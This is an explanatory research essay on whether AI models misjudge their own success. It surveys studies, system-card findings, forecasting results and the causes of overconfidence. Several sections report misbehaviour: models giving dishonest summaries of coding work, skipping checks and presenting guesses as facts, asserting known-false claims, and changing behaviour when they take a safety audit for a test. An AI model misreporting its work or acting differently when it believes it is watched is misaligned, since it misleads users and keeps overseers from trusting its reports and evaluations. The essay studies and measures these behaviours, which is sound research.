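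Models may be better at recognising a difficult task than at noticing that an attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state its chance of success at each step of simulated household chores. The agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it found it harder to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly finds that signs of uncertainty early in a long research task don't predict whether the agent will fail.

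### Overstated success in system cards

Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results, contain some evidence from real work. Most of this evidence concerns models' reports, which can differ from their beliefs.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to. Neither result is evidence of a mistaken belief, because both models seem to have expressed more confidence than they had.

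Models' claims about their finished work can be wrong in the same way. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This improvement doesn't show whether Fable 5 is better at judging its work or only more honest about it.

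The same card covers 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about those sessions, describes how Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An overconfident agent would skip such checks, but so would an agent that had learned that nobody reviews its work.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), contains a clearer sign of misjudgement. When experts used the model to plan difficult biology projects, it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work and was, according to the card, "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This result isn't directly comparable with the others because the error concerns the value of ideas rather than the chance of completing a task.

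### Forecasts about the world

AI systems now do much better at forecasting events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots on the site Metaculus. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
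| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On another test, Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July.

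These scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration, and they compare bots with people rather than with a perfect forecaster. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested calibration more directly by asking two models for the probability that various facts were true of a car crash, given the police report. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated, while Claude Fable 5.1 overestimated how common the facts were. GPT-5.6 Sol has almost the same name as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which badly overestimated its chances with the conjectures. Reading a police report is a much easier task, but the contrast suggests that a model can estimate probabilities well and still misjudge its own chances of success.

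One likely reason is that a forecaster can look up how often similar events have happened, whereas a new model has no record of its own results unless somebody provides one.

### The belief that a situation is a test

Models can also be wrong about whether anything is at stake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses how often recent Claude models treated a safety audit as a test and let this influence what they did. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence. The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

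That belief is true in an audit but would be mistaken in real use. The audit figures can't show how often it occurs in real use, so Anthropic would have to apply the same analysis to ordinary sessions to measure that.

Even a low error rate could matter, because real conversations vastly outnumber tests. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and that a model recognises 43% of tests but mistakes 1% of real conversations for tests. Among 100,000 conversations, it would identify 43 tests and mistake 999 real conversations for tests, so about 96% of the conversations it took for tests would be real.

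Training is unlikely to stop a model from mistaking real use for a test. Nearly every training task is an exercise that somebody set up and scored, so a model is usually right to assume it is being tested. That assumption becomes false only when customers start using the model, and by then its weights no longer change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

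The same awareness could affect the studies of overconfidence. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that the researchers were judging the accuracy of the estimates rather than the work. If a model estimates more carefully when it knows this, it could be more overconfident in ordinary work than the experiment suggests.

### What causes the overconfidence

Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models often fail, so a model that judges its average ability accurately will still overestimate its results if it doesn't know how hard the benchmark is. Feedback should correct this error. In the contract experiment, feedback helped some models but hardly changed GPT-4.1's estimates, so the choice of tasks explains at most part of the gap.

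A model's estimate of its own success depends heavily on how the question is worded. In May 2026, *Beyond Confidence* reported estimates based on questions about how much effort a task would take, how able the model was to do it and how confident it was. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success for some of the models on a standard set of tasks. A negative number means underconfidence.

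| | Asked about effort | Asked about ability | Asked about confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −17 points | −8 points | −3 points |
| GPT | 2 points | 0 points | 11 points |
| Gemini | 2 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Llama | −12 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| Qwen (4 billion parameters) | 5 points | 37 points | 41 points |

For Llama, changing the question moved the gap between predicted and actual success by 37 points and turned underconfidence into overconfidence, so no single number measures how overconfident a model is. But wording alone doesn't explain the results on harder tasks, where models remained overconfident when Barkan and colleagues warned them about costly mistakes, when Suvarna and colleagues simply asked for a probability, and when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs.

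The optimism could come from imitating human writing. People overestimate their results on hard tasks, and a model that learns from their writing might do the same. All three of Suvarna and colleagues' models had slightly larger gaps on the harder set of tasks, which fits this explanation, but the same would be true of any forecaster who was unsure how hard the tasks were. But much writing about AI describes older, weaker systems, which should make a new model underestimate itself. The best test would be to ask a model for estimates after the first stage of training, before any rewards. If it is already optimistic then, rewards didn't create the optimism. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage, which is evidence against imitation as the source, but the finding concerned multiple-choice questions, not long tasks.

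The evidence that ordinary training does not correct the error is much stronger. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that rewarding an agent for accurate estimates as well as for completing its chores cut its calibration error from 42 points to less than 12, and the agent completed as many chores as before. If overconfidence had been helping the agent to succeed, removing most of it should have reduced the number of chores it completed. A lack of correction explains why the error lasts, but the usual tendency to overestimate must have another cause.

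If selection favoured overconfidence, training for success should raise a model's estimates of its success rate more than the rate itself. Suvarna and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Tmax-9B's success rate is 13 points higher on the easier tasks and 10 points higher on the harder ones, but its estimates are about 3 and 7 points lower. The gap between estimated and actual success shrank mainly because the model improved. This is only one pair of small models, but the result fits better with training having no direct effect on overconfidence than with training rewarding it. The contract experiment also gives no sign that overconfidence is an advantage, since models earned more when they became choosier.

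Selection may favour confident wording without the belief behind it, which is harder to rule out and would fit what Anthropic saw in Opus 5. To test for this, researchers could let a model choose between attempting a task and entering a lottery with known odds, where both pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Because the amounts are the same, the model's attitude to risk shouldn't affect its choice. A model that states an 80% chance of completing the task but chooses a lottery with a 60% chance of winning isn't acting on its stated estimate. If it turns down a 75% lottery to attempt a task that it completes half the time, its choices are overconfident as well as its wording.
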